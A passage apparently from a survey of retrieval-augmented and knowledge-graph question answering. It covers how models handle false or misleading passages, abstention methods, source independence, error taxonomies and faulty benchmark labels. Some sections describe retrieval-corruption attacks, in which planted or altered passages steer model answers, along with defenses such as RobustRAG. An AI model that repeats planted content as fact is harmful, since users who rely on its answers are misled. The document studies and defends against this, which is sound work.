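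A model follows false passages more often when there are more of them. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) found that altered text misled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in 35.7% of cases with one altered passage, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three.

### Missing and misleading evidence

Setiawan's study, from August 2026, tested whether prompts can make small models abstain when a passage is false. It used 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, and gave the models five passages at a time under four conditions:

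- **Supportive:** all five places hold a correct passage, with repeats where necessary.
- **Degraded:** three places hold a correct passage, and the other two hold related passages without the answer.
- **Missing:** all five passages are related but lack the answer.
- **Misleading:** one passage is altered, and the other four lack the answer.

The misleading condition covers only the 532 questions for which the program could make a clean alteration. The three models had between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often they answered, averaged over the models and the two question sets.

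| Method | Missing | Misleading | Supportive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mention of abstaining | about 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to abstain if the passages lack enough information | under 1% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| The same, after reasoning step by step | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Second pass, comparing two answers | under 1% | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Second pass, comparing memory with the passages | under 1% | 14.0% | 54.7% |

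Given a plain instruction to abstain, the models did so on more than 99% of questions with missing evidence but only 58.4% of those with misleading evidence. Under the same instruction, 63% of the answers they gave to misleading passages repeated the planted answer, and 3% were correct. Having the models reason before answering made little difference.

The models were instructed to use only the passages and to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. An altered passage contains enough information, so a model that repeated the planted answer arguably followed the instruction. Setiawan counts every such answer as a failure, but also concludes that prompts like these test whether the context is sufficient, not whether it is correct.

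Across all five methods, the models abstained on 81.7% of misleading cases in HotpotQA, compared with 52.4% in Natural Questions. Setiawan suggests that altering one fact in HotpotQA disrupts a chain of several, which makes the alteration easier to notice. But HotpotQA questions need two passages, and the misleading condition seems to include only the altered one, so the models may have abstained in some cases because evidence was missing.

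Setiawan tested no model above 8 billion parameters, and it's hard to guess how the results would differ for larger ones. A larger model has memorized more facts, so it might detect more of the alterations. But it also tends to follow instructions better, and the instructions here were to rely on the passages, so it might answer from the altered text anyway.

### Comparing the passages with the model's memory

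For the last two methods in the table, the model also answers from memory, without any passages. If it has no answer from memory, or reports confidence below 50 out of 100, the system keeps the answer from the passages. Otherwise, the first method abstains if the two answers differ, and the second abstains if a separate entailment classifier finds that any passage contradicts the answer from memory.

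Compared with the plain instruction, the first version removed 68% of the answers to misleading passages, but also 58% of the answers to supportive ones. It abstained on about half of the questions that the models had answered correctly from supportive passages. From memory, the models correctly answered only 12.0% of the questions in the misleading condition, so a disagreement between memory and passage was weak evidence against the passage.

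The second version looks better, since it removed only 31% of the answers when the passages were supportive. But in the degraded condition, where two of the five passages lacked the answer, it removed 48%. Irrelevant passages evidently trigger the check too, and search results usually include some. Both versions also fail to remove a false answer when memory and the altered passage agree on it.

That last failure is probably common with popular misconceptions. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials in which a tool or a user proposed an answer to one of 12 models. In one example, a calculator reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127. The models adopted a wrong answer more readily if they had already considered it likely, so checking a source against the model's memory is least useful when the source's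 errors resemble the model's own.

They describe the effect of a proposed answer as

new odds = (old odds)^*w* × strength of the evidence

where the odds compare the proposed answer with another one. Under Bayes' rule, *w* is 1. On arithmetic problems it was between 0.20 and 0.65, so a model that started with odds of 9 to 1 against the proposal behaved as if they were between 1.6 to 1 and 4.2 to 1. The models gave too little weight to what they already knew.

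On one set of logic problems, models that had correctly rejected an answer when asked to check it still adopted that answer in 93% to 100% of cases when solving the problem. A developer who relies on such a check should therefore have a separate program enforce its result, as Setiawan's two-pass methods do.

### SABER

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Abstain?*, describe a system called SABER that estimates separately whether the model's memory and the retrieved text will lead to a right answer. It works like this:

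1. The model reads the question alone, and SABER records its internal state, meaning the numbers that the network computes as it reads.
2. The model reasons its way to an answer three times from memory and three times from the retrieved text.
3. The model rereads each piece of reasoning with an instruction to judge it. SABER records the internal states again and averages them for each source.
4. Two small predictors use these records to estimate the probability that the answer from memory is right and the probability that the answer from the text is right.
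5. If both probabilities are below 0.5, SABER abstains. Otherwise, it gives the answer with the higher probability.

Zhu and colleagues trained the predictors on questions with known answers, so the labels are based on whether an answer is correct rather than whether the text supports it. SABER can therefore reject an answer that the text fully supports. The researchers compared SABER with ordinary retrieval in which the model could reply "I don't know".

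| Model | SABER: coverage | SABER: selective risk | Ordinary retrieval: coverage | Ordinary retrieval: selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0% | 16.2% | 72.9% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.5% | 12.9% | 87.1% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.6% | 17.2% | 79.4% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 60.0% | 17.0% | 79.5% | 46.1% |

SABER answered fewer questions but cut the risk by more than half. At these error rates, answering is better than abstaining only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about five to seven times the benefit of a right one. A developer can raise the threshold if wrong answers would do more harm than that.

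When SABER uses memory, the user gets an answer without a source to check. SABER also needs access to the model's internal states, which companies that sell access to closed models don't usually provide. Because the training and test questions came from the same five datasets, the predictors may have learned to recognize how those datasets' false passages were written. All the models were small, as in Setiawan's study.

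### Transcribing facts that a model disbelieves

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, tested whether models silently correct input facts that conflict with what they learned in training. Such corrections might reduce the harm from a false source, but they would make a true source with surprising news less useful. The researchers took triples with local Czech and Slovak facts, made false versions by swapping in other names and dates, and had nine open models write each set of triples as sentences.

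The false versions were almost as faithful to the triples as the true ones. They scored 0.049 points lower on a scale from 1 to 5, as rated by the language model Kimi K3. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the gap was 0.177 points, but its ratings agreed less well with human ratings.

The models often failed to recognize false facts, which limits what the results show about disbelief. The best model correctly sorted 54.2% of the triples into true, altered and invented, compared with 33% for guessing. Kochelka and colleagues therefore also grouped the results by how each model classified the triples. The large models scored 4.94 on triples they classified as true and 4.92 on those they classified as altered, so the conclusion holds for them.

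There were exceptions. For example, Llama 4 Scout was told to preserve every value, but when a triple dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, it wrote the real year, 1620.

### Conflicting personal records

When sources disagree, a system can at least detect that something is wrong. Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026) tested this in *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* with records of 480 invented people. Each person had a profile, a planner, daily self-reports, an activity log and device data. The profile could be out of date, the plans tended to be optimistic, and the device data had missing days. Systems had to either abstain or answer questions about topics such as exercise, sleep and work.

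Language models rarely abstained. DeepSeek V3.2 never did, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 235B abstained on fewer than 2% of questions, and GPT-5.4 on roughly 5% to 8%. These models are much larger than Setiawan's, so small models aren't the only ones that rarely abstain when sources are doubtful. The best language model answered 95.4% of the questions, and 29.0% of its answers were wrong.

A simpler statistical program did better. It learned from people whose true habits it knew how often each kind of record gives each value when the true value is different. For example, if planners usually list more exercise than people actually do, a high figure in a planner is only weak evidence that the true figure is high. The program answered 78.3% of the questions with an error rate of 14.7%. Describing each record's bias to the language models raised their accuracy by only 0.8 to 5.9 points.

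The comparison favors the program because it had training examples that the language models lacked. The program also relies on biases staying the same from person to person, as they did in this artificial data.

### Counting sources that agree

In the tests of personal records, using the single best record for each question was right 77.3% of the time. A majority vote, the most obvious remedy for a false source, did worse, at about 69%, because several records were often wrong in the same direction.

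Copying makes this problem worse. Suppose that the Halden Museum is equally likely to stand in Torvik or Brenvik, and that an article on the subject is right 80% of the time. One article that names Brenvik makes the odds 4 to 1 in its favor. If *n* articles make their errors independently and all name Brenvik, the odds are

(0.8/0.2)^*n* = 4^*n*

With three such articles, the odds are 64 to 1, or a probability of about 98%. But if two of the three copied the first without checking, they would repeat any error in it, so the odds remain 4 to 1, or 80%. If another independent article names Torvik, Brenvik leads three to one by article count, but the evidence is evenly balanced because each name has only one original source.

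Systems often present copies as if they were independent support. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from a commercial search assistant that had passed a correctness check. In 33.2% of them, the assistant cited several web pages that went back to the same origin. They count an answer as well supported only if its sources have at least two independent origins. Checking for independence is harder than counting pages, because copied text isn't always attributed. Even independent writers can also share a misconception.

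### Ranking sources by authority or date

Language models already give some weight to a source's authority. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting tables about an invented person, place or product and varied the source named for each. The models favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. Additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while preserving at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

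Most of the models put most of their probability on one of the two conflicting values even when they could reply that the question can't be answered. Naming the sources usually made little difference.

Asking a model to first judge how trustworthy its sources are may not help much. In an experiment reported in *ConflictScore* (2026), this step raised a model's score on TruthfulQA from 85.03 to 85.19.

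Publication dates help when a fact has changed. If a museum has moved, an article published after the move is better evidence of its address than one published before. But a new article can still repeat the old address. An attacker can also fake a date or raise a page's search ranking, so Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, rely on neither dates nor rankings.

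### Tolerating a limited number of corrupted passages

Xiang and colleagues prove that their system, RobustRAG, withstands a limited number of corrupted passages, whatever those passages contain. The language model reads each passage separately and RobustRAG then combines the answers, so one corrupted passage can affect only one of them.

The proof is simplest for multiple-choice questions, where each passage in effect gets one vote. Suppose six sound passages lead to "Torvik" and three to "Brenvik". One corrupted passage can raise Brenvik's total only to four, so Torvik still wins. In general, the leading answer is safe if its lead among the sound passages exceeds the number of corrupted ones. For open questions, RobustRAG keeps only the keywords that occur in enough of the separate answers, and the model writes its final answer from those.

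With ten passages, one of them corrupted, RobustRAG guaranteed a right answer on 69% to 71% of the multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of the questions with short open answers. These are minimums, and performance against real attacks was better. Two kinds of attack made undefended systems give the attacker's answer to 37% to 97% of the short-answer questions, but systems using RobustRAG gave it to at most 15%. The guarantee falls to zero when half of the passages are corrupted. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

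In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of times the language model has to run by combining the passages before it reads them. Their method forms every group of *n* passages from the *K* that the search returned and looks for a point close to more than half of the groups. With at most ε corrupted passages, the groups without any corruption are in the majority if

C(*K* − ε, *n*) > ½ · C(*K*, *n*)

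where C(*K*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* items from *K*. Ten passages form 45 pairs. With two corrupted passages, 28 pairs are clean, which is a majority, but with three only 21 are. The theorem limits how far corruption can shift the combined representation of the passages. It doesn't guarantee that the answer is right.

Both methods assume a limit on the number of corrupted passages, even when those passages share a source. If five websites copy one false press release and all five appear among ten results, half of the passages are corrupted and RobustRAG's guarantee no longer holds. The proofs also don't help when the uncorrupted passages are wrong. If the museum has moved to Brenvik and six uncorrupted but outdated articles still say Torvik, the guarantee applies to the wrong answer. Reading passages separately also fails on questions that need facts from two of them, though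 Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions first.

The voting argument also gives a possible rule for abstention. If a system assumes that at most two of the passages it received are corrupted, it can answer when the leading answer is more than two votes ahead and abstain otherwise.

### Whether to follow a doubtful source

Researchers disagree about what a system should do when it has reason to doubt its source, and they score the same behavior in opposite ways. Kochelka and colleagues lower a model's score for correcting a false fact, whereas Setiawan counts any answer to a misleading passage as a failure, even a correct one. Zhao and colleagues give their highest rating to answers that attribute a conflict to the sources involved and weigh their authority and dates.

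The best reason to follow the source is that it may be more reliable than the system's doubts about it. People supply documents because they contain things the model doesn't know, such as a new address or a company's own rules, and Setiawan's models answered only about one question in eight correctly from memory. A user can also check a faithful report against the source, but may never notice if the system corrects the source without saying so. However, following the source lets more of its errors into the answers. *RAG-Stress* (2026) compared instructions to put the documents first with instructions that allowed prior knowledge. Two models repeated altered statements more often when told to put the documents first, with no clear increase in how often the documents corrected the models' own mistakes.

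Reporting what the source says with a warning keeps the information available without endorsing it. "The article places the museum in Brenvik" is true even if the museum is in Torvik, provided that the system read the article correctly. This approach suits cases where good sources disagree. Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026) found in *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer* that handbooks for transplant patients from different institutions give conflicting advice. A patient is better off knowing about the conflict than getting only whichever handbook the search returned. But a warning leaves the user to decide what to believe, and the user may be less able to do that than the system.

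Abstention makes most sense when a mistake would be serious and the user is likely to act on the answer, because a citation can make a false answer more convincing. But abstention also loses good answers, and Setiawan's first two-pass method lost about half of them.

Much of this disagreement disappears once the user's question is clear. If the user asks what a handbook recommends, the system should report the recommendation even if it is bad advice. If the user asks about the world, a warning seems the better default, with abstention when a mistake would cause severe harm. The system can only warn or abstain if it has some reason for doubt, and a single convincingly altered passage about an obscure museum doesn't provide one.

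## Error analyses of traceable but incorrect answers

When a traceable but incorrect answer passes a working checker, one of the four premises must have failed: the source is false, the system misread the source, it misread the question, or it used an invalid rule. Several groups of researchers have sorted real errors by hand, either by stage of the system or by kind of mistake, but most of their categories correspond to the failure of one of these premises.

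*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 types of error, with examples from a system that answers questions about finance, law and medicine. A check should stop many of these errors, since a working checker rejects invented content and a system should abstain if its search misses the evidence. The researchers traced 284 of 377 errors to steps before the language model wrote its answer, such as cutting documents into pieces and searching them.

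Sorting errors by hand is slow, but programs still do it poorly. A language model matched the researchers' error types only 40.3% of the time. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,243 web searches by language models that ended in wrong answers. Its best automatic method named the same root cause as the human annotator in 54.8% of cases. Only one person labeled each search, so it isn't known how often two people would have agreed.

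### False, outdated and one-sided sources

Suppose a newspaper wrongly reports that the Halden Museum is in Torvik, and the claim is added to the graph. The answer "Torvik" matches the triple, and the triple matches the article, so checking the answer against either one would not reveal the error.

Leung and colleagues list 16 types of error that arise inside the system and exclude "faults in the corpus". That makes sense for engineers who want to repair a system, but a system with none of these errors could still give false answers.

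Liang and colleagues come closer to counting such cases. In 16.5% of the failed searches, the root cause was that the model relied on a source without verifying it. For example, it used a snippet from a results page without opening the article, or a secondary source where the question needed the original. Some of those sources may have been accurate, since a model can also misunderstand a snippet from an accurate page.

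A second, independent source can expose a false fact. *Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (Ma, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes SHARP, a system that compares a triple with the rest of the graph, Wikipedia and the web. On test sets in which half of the triples were false, SHARP correctly judged 87.1% of Freebase triples and 93.6% of Wikidata triples. The researchers classified the 191 errors from one run on each set and found 22 in which SHARP had accepted a false triple because it seemed plausible. A triple that places a museum in a neighboring town could easily cause this kind of error. The researchers also read the evidence behind 100 correct verdicts and found that it supported only 84 of them.

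A fact can also become false after it is recorded, as when the museum moves to Brenvik and the graph still places it in Torvik. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, found a real case in WebQuestionsSP, where the reference answer to a question about the current president of Peru is Ollanta Humala, whose term ended in 2016.

No recent study seems to have measured how many facts in a large knowledge graph are outdated. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021) treated removed and "deprecated" statements as signs of low quality in a graph of 1.15 billion statements. But editors deprecate statements that are invalid, not those that are outdated, as *Discovering Implicational Knowledge in Wikidata* (2019) explains. The number of deprecated statements is therefore a poor estimate of how many are outdated.

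*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) gives a newer figure for a much smaller graph. It followed 11,157 facts through the revision histories of 107 Wikipedia articles. Later revisions replaced 68.2% of the facts, and the median lifetime was 99 days. However, the articles include fast-moving subjects such as ChatGPT and Ukraine. Some of the facts come from opening sentences and section summaries, which editors can reword even when nothing in the world has changed. The figure probably reflects editing habits more than how quickly facts become false.

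To catch outdated facts, a system can store the date when someone last confirmed each one and recheck it on a schedule. The schedule should depend on the relation, because a museum's director changes more often than its town. When a fact changes, the system may still need the old version, since a user may ask where the museum stood in 1990. *StaleBench* (2026) argues against overwriting old facts where the history is itself the record, as in audits or disputes about a person. It also tests keeping the old fact and marking it as no longer valid, which takes more storage.

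A source can also be one-sided. Suppose every document about the Halden Museum's new wing comes from the museum's press office. A system asked whether the wing was a success will find plenty of support for "yes", and each supporting statement may be true. The same problem can arise with the conflicting handbooks for transplant patients if a search returns only one of them. None of these error studies counts such cases separately, and a check for support can't detect them. The remedy is to search for sources with other interests, such as a local newspaper, and to tell the user whose view the answer reports.

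### Misreading the source

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, used language models to extract triples from Chinese diabetes guidelines. Experts labeled 1,888 triples from the 2024 edition, judged 859 wrong, and sorted those into five types.

| Type of error | Share of the 859 | The same error in the Halden example |
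| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual error | 58.2% | The article does not name a founder, but the triple names Mara Lind. |
| Entity error | 21.1% | The article gives the address of the Halden Maritime Museum, and the triple assigns it to the Halden Museum. |
| Imprecise relation | 10.8% | Lind directed one exhibition at the museum, but the triple has her directing the museum. |
| Dropped condition | 6.6% | Entry is free on the first Sunday of the month, but the triple makes it free always. |
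| Reversed relation | 3.3% | The museum bought the Torvik Gallery, but the triple has the gallery buying the museum. |

A "factual error" here is a triple that contradicts its passage or has no support in it, which means the system misread the source. The name is confusing because a triple that faithfully repeated a medically wrong guideline would not count as a factual error.

A check against the finished graph misses all five kinds of error, because the mistake is already in the triple. Hu and colleagues tried two ways to find wrong triples earlier. The first compares each triple with a list of known entities and relations, and with the types of entity that each relation can join. Only an estimated 47.6% of the triples that did best on this test were correct. The test can't distinguish a triple that puts the museum in the wrong town from one that puts it in the right town, because both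 have the same form.

The second way is to run three language models and see whether they extract the same triple. All three agreed on 82 of the wrong triples. Factual errors made up 40.2% of these, compared with 65.0% of the wrong triples that only one model extracted. Entity errors and imprecise relations together made up another 58.5%. This makes sense, since three models are unlikely to invent the same fact, but one ambiguous sentence can mislead them all. The researchers don't report how many correct triples in the sample had full agreement, so we can't calculate the error rate for triples with full agreement. Agreement was still somewhat informative, since a score that depended only on agreement in this test ranked a correct triple above a wrong one about 70% of the time.

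The best way to catch these errors is to compare each triple with its passage. Hu and colleagues store a link to the passage with every triple so that reviewers can do this. Their experts made this comparison to assign their labels, but Hu and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed with one another.

Better searching doesn't help much when the model misreads what it finds. When Leung and colleagues improved how their system splits and searches documents, wrong answers fell from 832 to 534, but misinterpretations fell only from 178 to 164. The misinterpretation counts rely on the language model's sorting, which is unreliable.

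### Namesakes and distorted relations

A program that builds a graph also has to determine which names refer to the same thing. If it merges the Halden Museum with the Halden Maritime Museum, the graph assigns every fact about either one to both. One bad merge can therefore cause dozens of wrong answers, each with a matching triple in the graph.

Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas*, examined 249 decisions about entities in a graph that their system, TRACE-KG, built from three technical standards. Eleven decisions (4.4%) merged different things, and 16 (6.4%) distorted an entity's attributes. In a separate sample of 120 entities, nine had duplicates that TRACE-KG should have merged. Duplicates are usually less harmful than false merges because they mostly make answers incomplete, but they can make a count wrong.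 The three standards come from one family and share their vocabulary, so the rates could be quite different in a graph of people, where namesakes like those that caused errors in CERTIFY are common. A program can check for false merges by comparing details that namesakes rarely share, such as founding dates and official identifiers.

The researchers also compared 64 triples with the passages they cited. Half came from tests the graph had passed and half from tests it had failed, so the results are not error rates for the whole graph. Thirteen of the 64 relations were faulty, as were 14 of the 128 subjects and objects. Of these 27 faults, 15 were accurate but broader than the passage, eight changed its meaning, and four had no basis in it.

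Most of these faults would be easy to miss. Someone who looks up the passage about Lind's exhibition will find her name, the museum's name and the verb "directed", and will notice the error only if they ask what she directed. A reviewer should therefore restate each triple as a full sentence and compare it with the passage. This also exposes reversed relations, which a check of entity types misses when both entities have the same type.

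### Dropped conditions in medicine

Only 57 of the 859 wrong triples in the guideline study omitted a condition, such as a disease stage or patient group. Hu and colleagues warn that these omissions may still carry substantial clinical risk, because they turn advice for specific circumstances into advice for everyone.

Suppose a guideline recommends a drug for patients with healthy kidneys, but the graph stores only that the drug treats the disease. If 95% of patients have healthy kidneys, advice based on this triple will be right for 95% of patients, and a test on typical patients will hardly reveal a problem. But the other 5%, the patients the kidney requirement is meant to protect, will all get the wrong advice. A doctor who follows the citation will find both the drug and the disease in the passage, and could overlook the kidney requirement when in a hurry.

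One of the study's questions asks which drugs people with hyperuricemia, an excess of uric acid in the blood, should use with caution. The graph correctly listed diuretics. The system also retrieved a guideline passage, which added that patients with gout, a disease that hyperuricemia can cause, should avoid diuretics altogether. A system that had only the graph could miss this distinction and give a patient with gout the milder warning.

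One remedy is to store the condition with the triple. TRACE-KG attaches notes, called qualifiers, that record when, where and under what circumstances a relation holds. In a test with 375 true statements, the graph supported 91.4% of them with qualifiers and 82.4% without. Removing the qualifiers reduced performance more than removing any of the other three components tested. The test measured how often the graph could support a true statement, so it doesn't show how many false answers the qualifiers prevent.

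A simpler remedy is to show the original passage with the answer. A program could also flag any triple stored without a condition if its source sentence contains a word such as "unless", "only" or "except". If the condition concerns the user, the system can ask the user about it, as NeSy-RAG does.

### Misreading the question

A system can read every source correctly and still answer a question the user didn't ask. For the earlier question about football leagues, the system used the wrong relation. In another case, a user asks where the museum stood in 1990 and gets its current address.

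The words in a question can also be ambiguous. If the Halden Museum opened in 1931 in a building from 1870, "How old is the Halden Museum?" has two reasonable answers. WebQuestionsSP includes a question about what George Wilson does for a living, and the reference answer is that he plays American football. Zhang and colleagues point out that the name also belongs to a character in *The Great Gatsby*, a comic strip character and several other athletes. A graph supports an answer for each George Wilson it contains, so the system should ask which one the user means.

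Sometimes the system answers a question similar to the one asked. A user who asks when a museum opened might get the year its new wing opened. In an example from Leung and colleagues, the system was asked for the facts of M. Harris's crimes. It replied that Harris was guilty of homicide and received a life sentence. The answer was true and in the documents, but it left out that Harris had killed a business partner by tampering with a car's brakes.

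In 19.1% of the failed searches, Liang and colleagues found that the model had accepted an answer that broke a condition in the question. One question asked for the smallest cube number that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two different ways. The model answered 1729, which is indeed such a sum:

1³ + 12³ = 9³ + 10³ = 1729

The model answered 1729, which is not a cube, since 12³ is 1728. It had ruled the number out for this reason early on but gave it anyway. Checking the equation would not have caught the error. No positive cube is the sum of two positive cubes, so the right response was to reject the question.

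Poor handling of candidate answers was an even more common cause, at 27.2%. Typically, the model settled on a candidate that fitted the most striking clues and never compared it properly with the others. In a quarter of all failures, the text the model had retrieved contained the correct answer. Models that searched more missed less evidence, but more of their failures came from mishandled candidates and ignored conditions.

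A checker that compares these answers only with the evidence will accept them, so it also needs the question. One method is to list every condition in the question and test the final answer against each, which would have caught 1729 with one line of arithmetic. But if the same model misreads the question while writing the list, the error will survive. Another is to show a second model only the answer and evidence, have it write the question they answer, and compare that question with the original. The system can also include its reading of the question in the answer, so that a user who sees "The new wing opened in 2012" instead of just "2012" can notice the mistake.

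### Correct facts and wrong conclusions

A system can draw a wrong conclusion from correct facts. For example, it may conclude that the Halden Museum has never closed because the documents mention no closure. In a similar case from Leung and colleagues, their system had information about a company's activities in 2018 but nothing about fundraising that December. It answered that the company had raised no funds that month, when it should have abstained. This is the same problem as with incomplete lists, and the check should accept such a "no" only if someone has declared the relevant part of the source complete.

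Arithmetic is another cause. Suppose the museum had 40,000 visitors in one year, including 15,000 children, and a system reports 55,000 visitors. Both numbers are in the source, so a checker that only looks for the cited figures accepts the answer. In a real example, the system was asked which of two companies had reduced its liabilities more. It named the right company but gave the reduction as $50 million instead of $30 million because it wrongly added two figures. In another, it put an event in December 2021 before one in October 2021. A program that repeats the calculation or compares the dates would catch both errors if it starts from the right figures. The second answer also had a wrong date, since the earlier event took place in September, and only a comparison with the documents would reveal that.

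The third cause is joining facts that were true at different times. Suppose Lind directed the museum from 2005 to 2015, and the museum moved to Brenvik in 2018. A system that ignores dates can use the earlier rule to conclude that she directed a museum in Brenvik, which was never true. Let her term run from *a* to *b*, and let the museum stand in the town from *c* to *d*. She directed a museum in that town only during the overlap:

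from max(*a*, *c*) to min(*b*, *d*)

Here the overlap would begin in 2018 and end in 2015, so there is no overlap. The rule is valid only if it checks for this.

The test needs a start and an end date for each fact. Wikidata can store both, and it has separate statements for the two marriages of Elizabeth Taylor and Richard Burton. A program that combined them into one marriage would wrongly report the couple as married between the two. Many facts have no dates, so the system can't test them. It can instead report each fact separately, with the date of its source, and leave out the conclusion.

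### True statements that mislead

Suppose a wheelchair user asks whether they can visit the upper floor of the Halden Museum. The source says that a lift goes there but is closed until spring. The system answers, "A lift goes to the upper floor." This is true and the source supports it, but it omits the closure, so the visitor may make a wasted journey.

People disagree about whether to call an answer incorrect if it is incomplete but contains nothing false. A checker judges the claims an answer makes, so it has no claim to reject in such an answer. Leung and colleagues count an answer as an error if it is correct but misses critical details, while others count it as right. The choice can change a result considerably. In the Wikipedia experiment by Wedge and colleagues, the system with a graph has a selective risk of 57% if all incomplete answers count as errors and 39% if only those with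 false claims do.

A reasonable test of whether an omission is an error is whether the missing information would change what the user believes about the question or does next. By that test, the answer about the lift is an error, but leaving out the name of the lift's manufacturer would not be. Such omissions matter more in medicine, as the gout example shows. "Use diuretics with caution" is true for hyperuricemia, but a patient who also has gout would act differently after reading the full passage. A system can reduce these errors by searching the passage, and others about the same subject, for exceptions to its answer before giving it, although it will still have to guess what the user intends to do.

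### Wrong answers in the benchmarks

The reference answers in a test can have the same faults as a system's answers. Zhang and colleagues examined more than 1,000 questions from 16 public test sets for question answering with knowledge graphs, and judged an average of 57% correct. The rate was lower for several sets used in the experiments described earlier.

| Test set | Questions examined | Judged correct |
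| --- | --- | --- |
| WebQuestionsSP | 100 | 52% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 300 | 49% |
| GrailQA, the basis of GrailQAbility | 60 | 30% |
| MetaQA | 60 | 20% |

The smaller samples give only rough estimates. For MetaQA, 12 correct questions out of 60 are compatible with a true share from about 11% to 32%.

Some reference answers are wrong. For the question of where Andy Murray started playing tennis, the reference answer is "2005". For the question of when Michael Jordan returned to the NBA, it is 1984, which Zhang and colleagues note is the year of his debut, not of his return in 1995. Other reference answers are outdated or list only one of several right answers. The audit also counted faulty questions, including some with no factual answer, such as what to do with children in Atlanta today. The share of false reference answers is therefore lower than the share of questions that failed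 the audit.

These faults can make selective risk look too low or too high. Suppose two systems answer the same 600 questions, 120 of which have outdated reference answers. The first uses the old graph and repeats all 120 outdated answers. The second uses current sources and answers those 120 correctly. Each also makes 30 errors on the other 480 questions.

| | System with the old graph | System with current sources |
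| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers that differ from the reference | 30 | 150 |
| Measured selective risk | 5% | 25% |
| Answers that are false | 150 | 30 |
| Actual selective risk | 25% | 5% |

The test ranks the two systems in the wrong order. Tuning an abstention threshold on these labels would teach the second system to abstain on the questions where current sources help most, because its apparent errors are mostly about facts that have changed. KG-Guard, the checker trained on WebQuestionsSP's reference answers, has presumably learned to flag some right answers for the same reason.

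If the reference answer lists only one of three right answers, a system that gives another is marked wrong. If a question is unclear, a system that sensibly abstains loses coverage, while one that guesses the intended meaning may score a point.

In one case from SHARP's error analysis, it is unclear whether SHARP or the test label was wrong. The triple linked Dat Nguyen, a football player born in 1975, with a football entry for the 1930s. SHARP rejected the triple because of the dates, but the test set labels it true, so the rejection counts as an error. Ma and colleagues suggest that the label reflects a looser connection to the team. They also warn that old labels can conflict with current information, so SHARP's accuracy measures agreement with labels that may be out of date.

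People can remove some of these faults by reviewing apparent errors. Liang and colleagues began with 1,674 searches that a language model had marked wrong, and their annotators discarded 431 for reasons including acceptable answers, ambiguous questions, outdated reference answers and damaged search records. The researchers don't report how many searches were discarded for each reason.

Reviewers also need to check a random sample of the answers that match the reference, because a system and its reference can contain the same error. In the example above, a review of only the apparent errors would miss the first system's 120 outdated answers.

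Zhang and colleagues built a replacement test set of 10,787 questions from Wikidata. A language model writes each question with an answer and a formal query, and a program runs the query to confirm that Wikidata returns the same answer. People checked 300 of the questions and judged 289 (96.3%) correct. The query confirms only that Wikidata supports the answer. The new answers will also become outdated, so a test set should record when someone last checked each one.

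### A useful check for each error

The shares reported in these studies can't be added together, because the researchers examined different systems and defined error types differently. The checks below all use information that an ordinary check for support ignores, such as a second source, the original passage, the dates or the wording of the question.

| Type of error | Premise that fails | Useful check |
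| --- | --- | --- |
| False fact in the source | The source is true | Compare it with a source of independent origin |
| Outdated fact | The source is true | Recheck facts on a schedule that depends on the relation |
| One-sided source | The source is true, taken as a whole | Search for sources with other interests |
| Triple without support in its passage | The system read the source correctly | Have a person or a separate program reread the passage |
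| Namesake or false merge | The system read the source correctly | Compare identifiers, dates and other details |
| Reversed or overly broad relation | The system read the source correctly | Restate the triple as a sentence and compare it with the passage |
| Dropped condition | The system read the source correctly | Store conditions with the triple and look for exceptions in the passage |
| Wrong relation, date or sense | The system read the question correctly | State the system's reading in the answer, or ask the user |
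| Nearby question or ignored condition | The system read the question correctly | Test the answer against every condition in the question |
| Missing fact treated as false | The rules are valid | Require a declaration that the list is complete |
| Wrong arithmetic or order of dates | The rules are valid | Repeat the calculation with a program |
| Facts from different times | The rules are valid | Test whether the periods overlap |
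| True answer that misleads by omission | None, if "incorrect" means false | Look for omitted facts that would change the user's decision |

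## Audits of systems in use

Outsiders who test a commercial product ask it questions as a customer would and grade the answers. They rarely control its sources or settings, so they usually can't delete a triple or alter a passage and watch what changes, as researchers can in a laboratory.

### Legal research tools

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three AI tools that search legal documents for American lawyers. They registered 202 questions in advance so they couldn't select the ones that made the tools look bad. The set included bar exam problems, questions about areas where the law had recently changed, and 22 questions with a false premise. They entered the questions by hand between March and May 2024, and people with legal expertise graded every answer.

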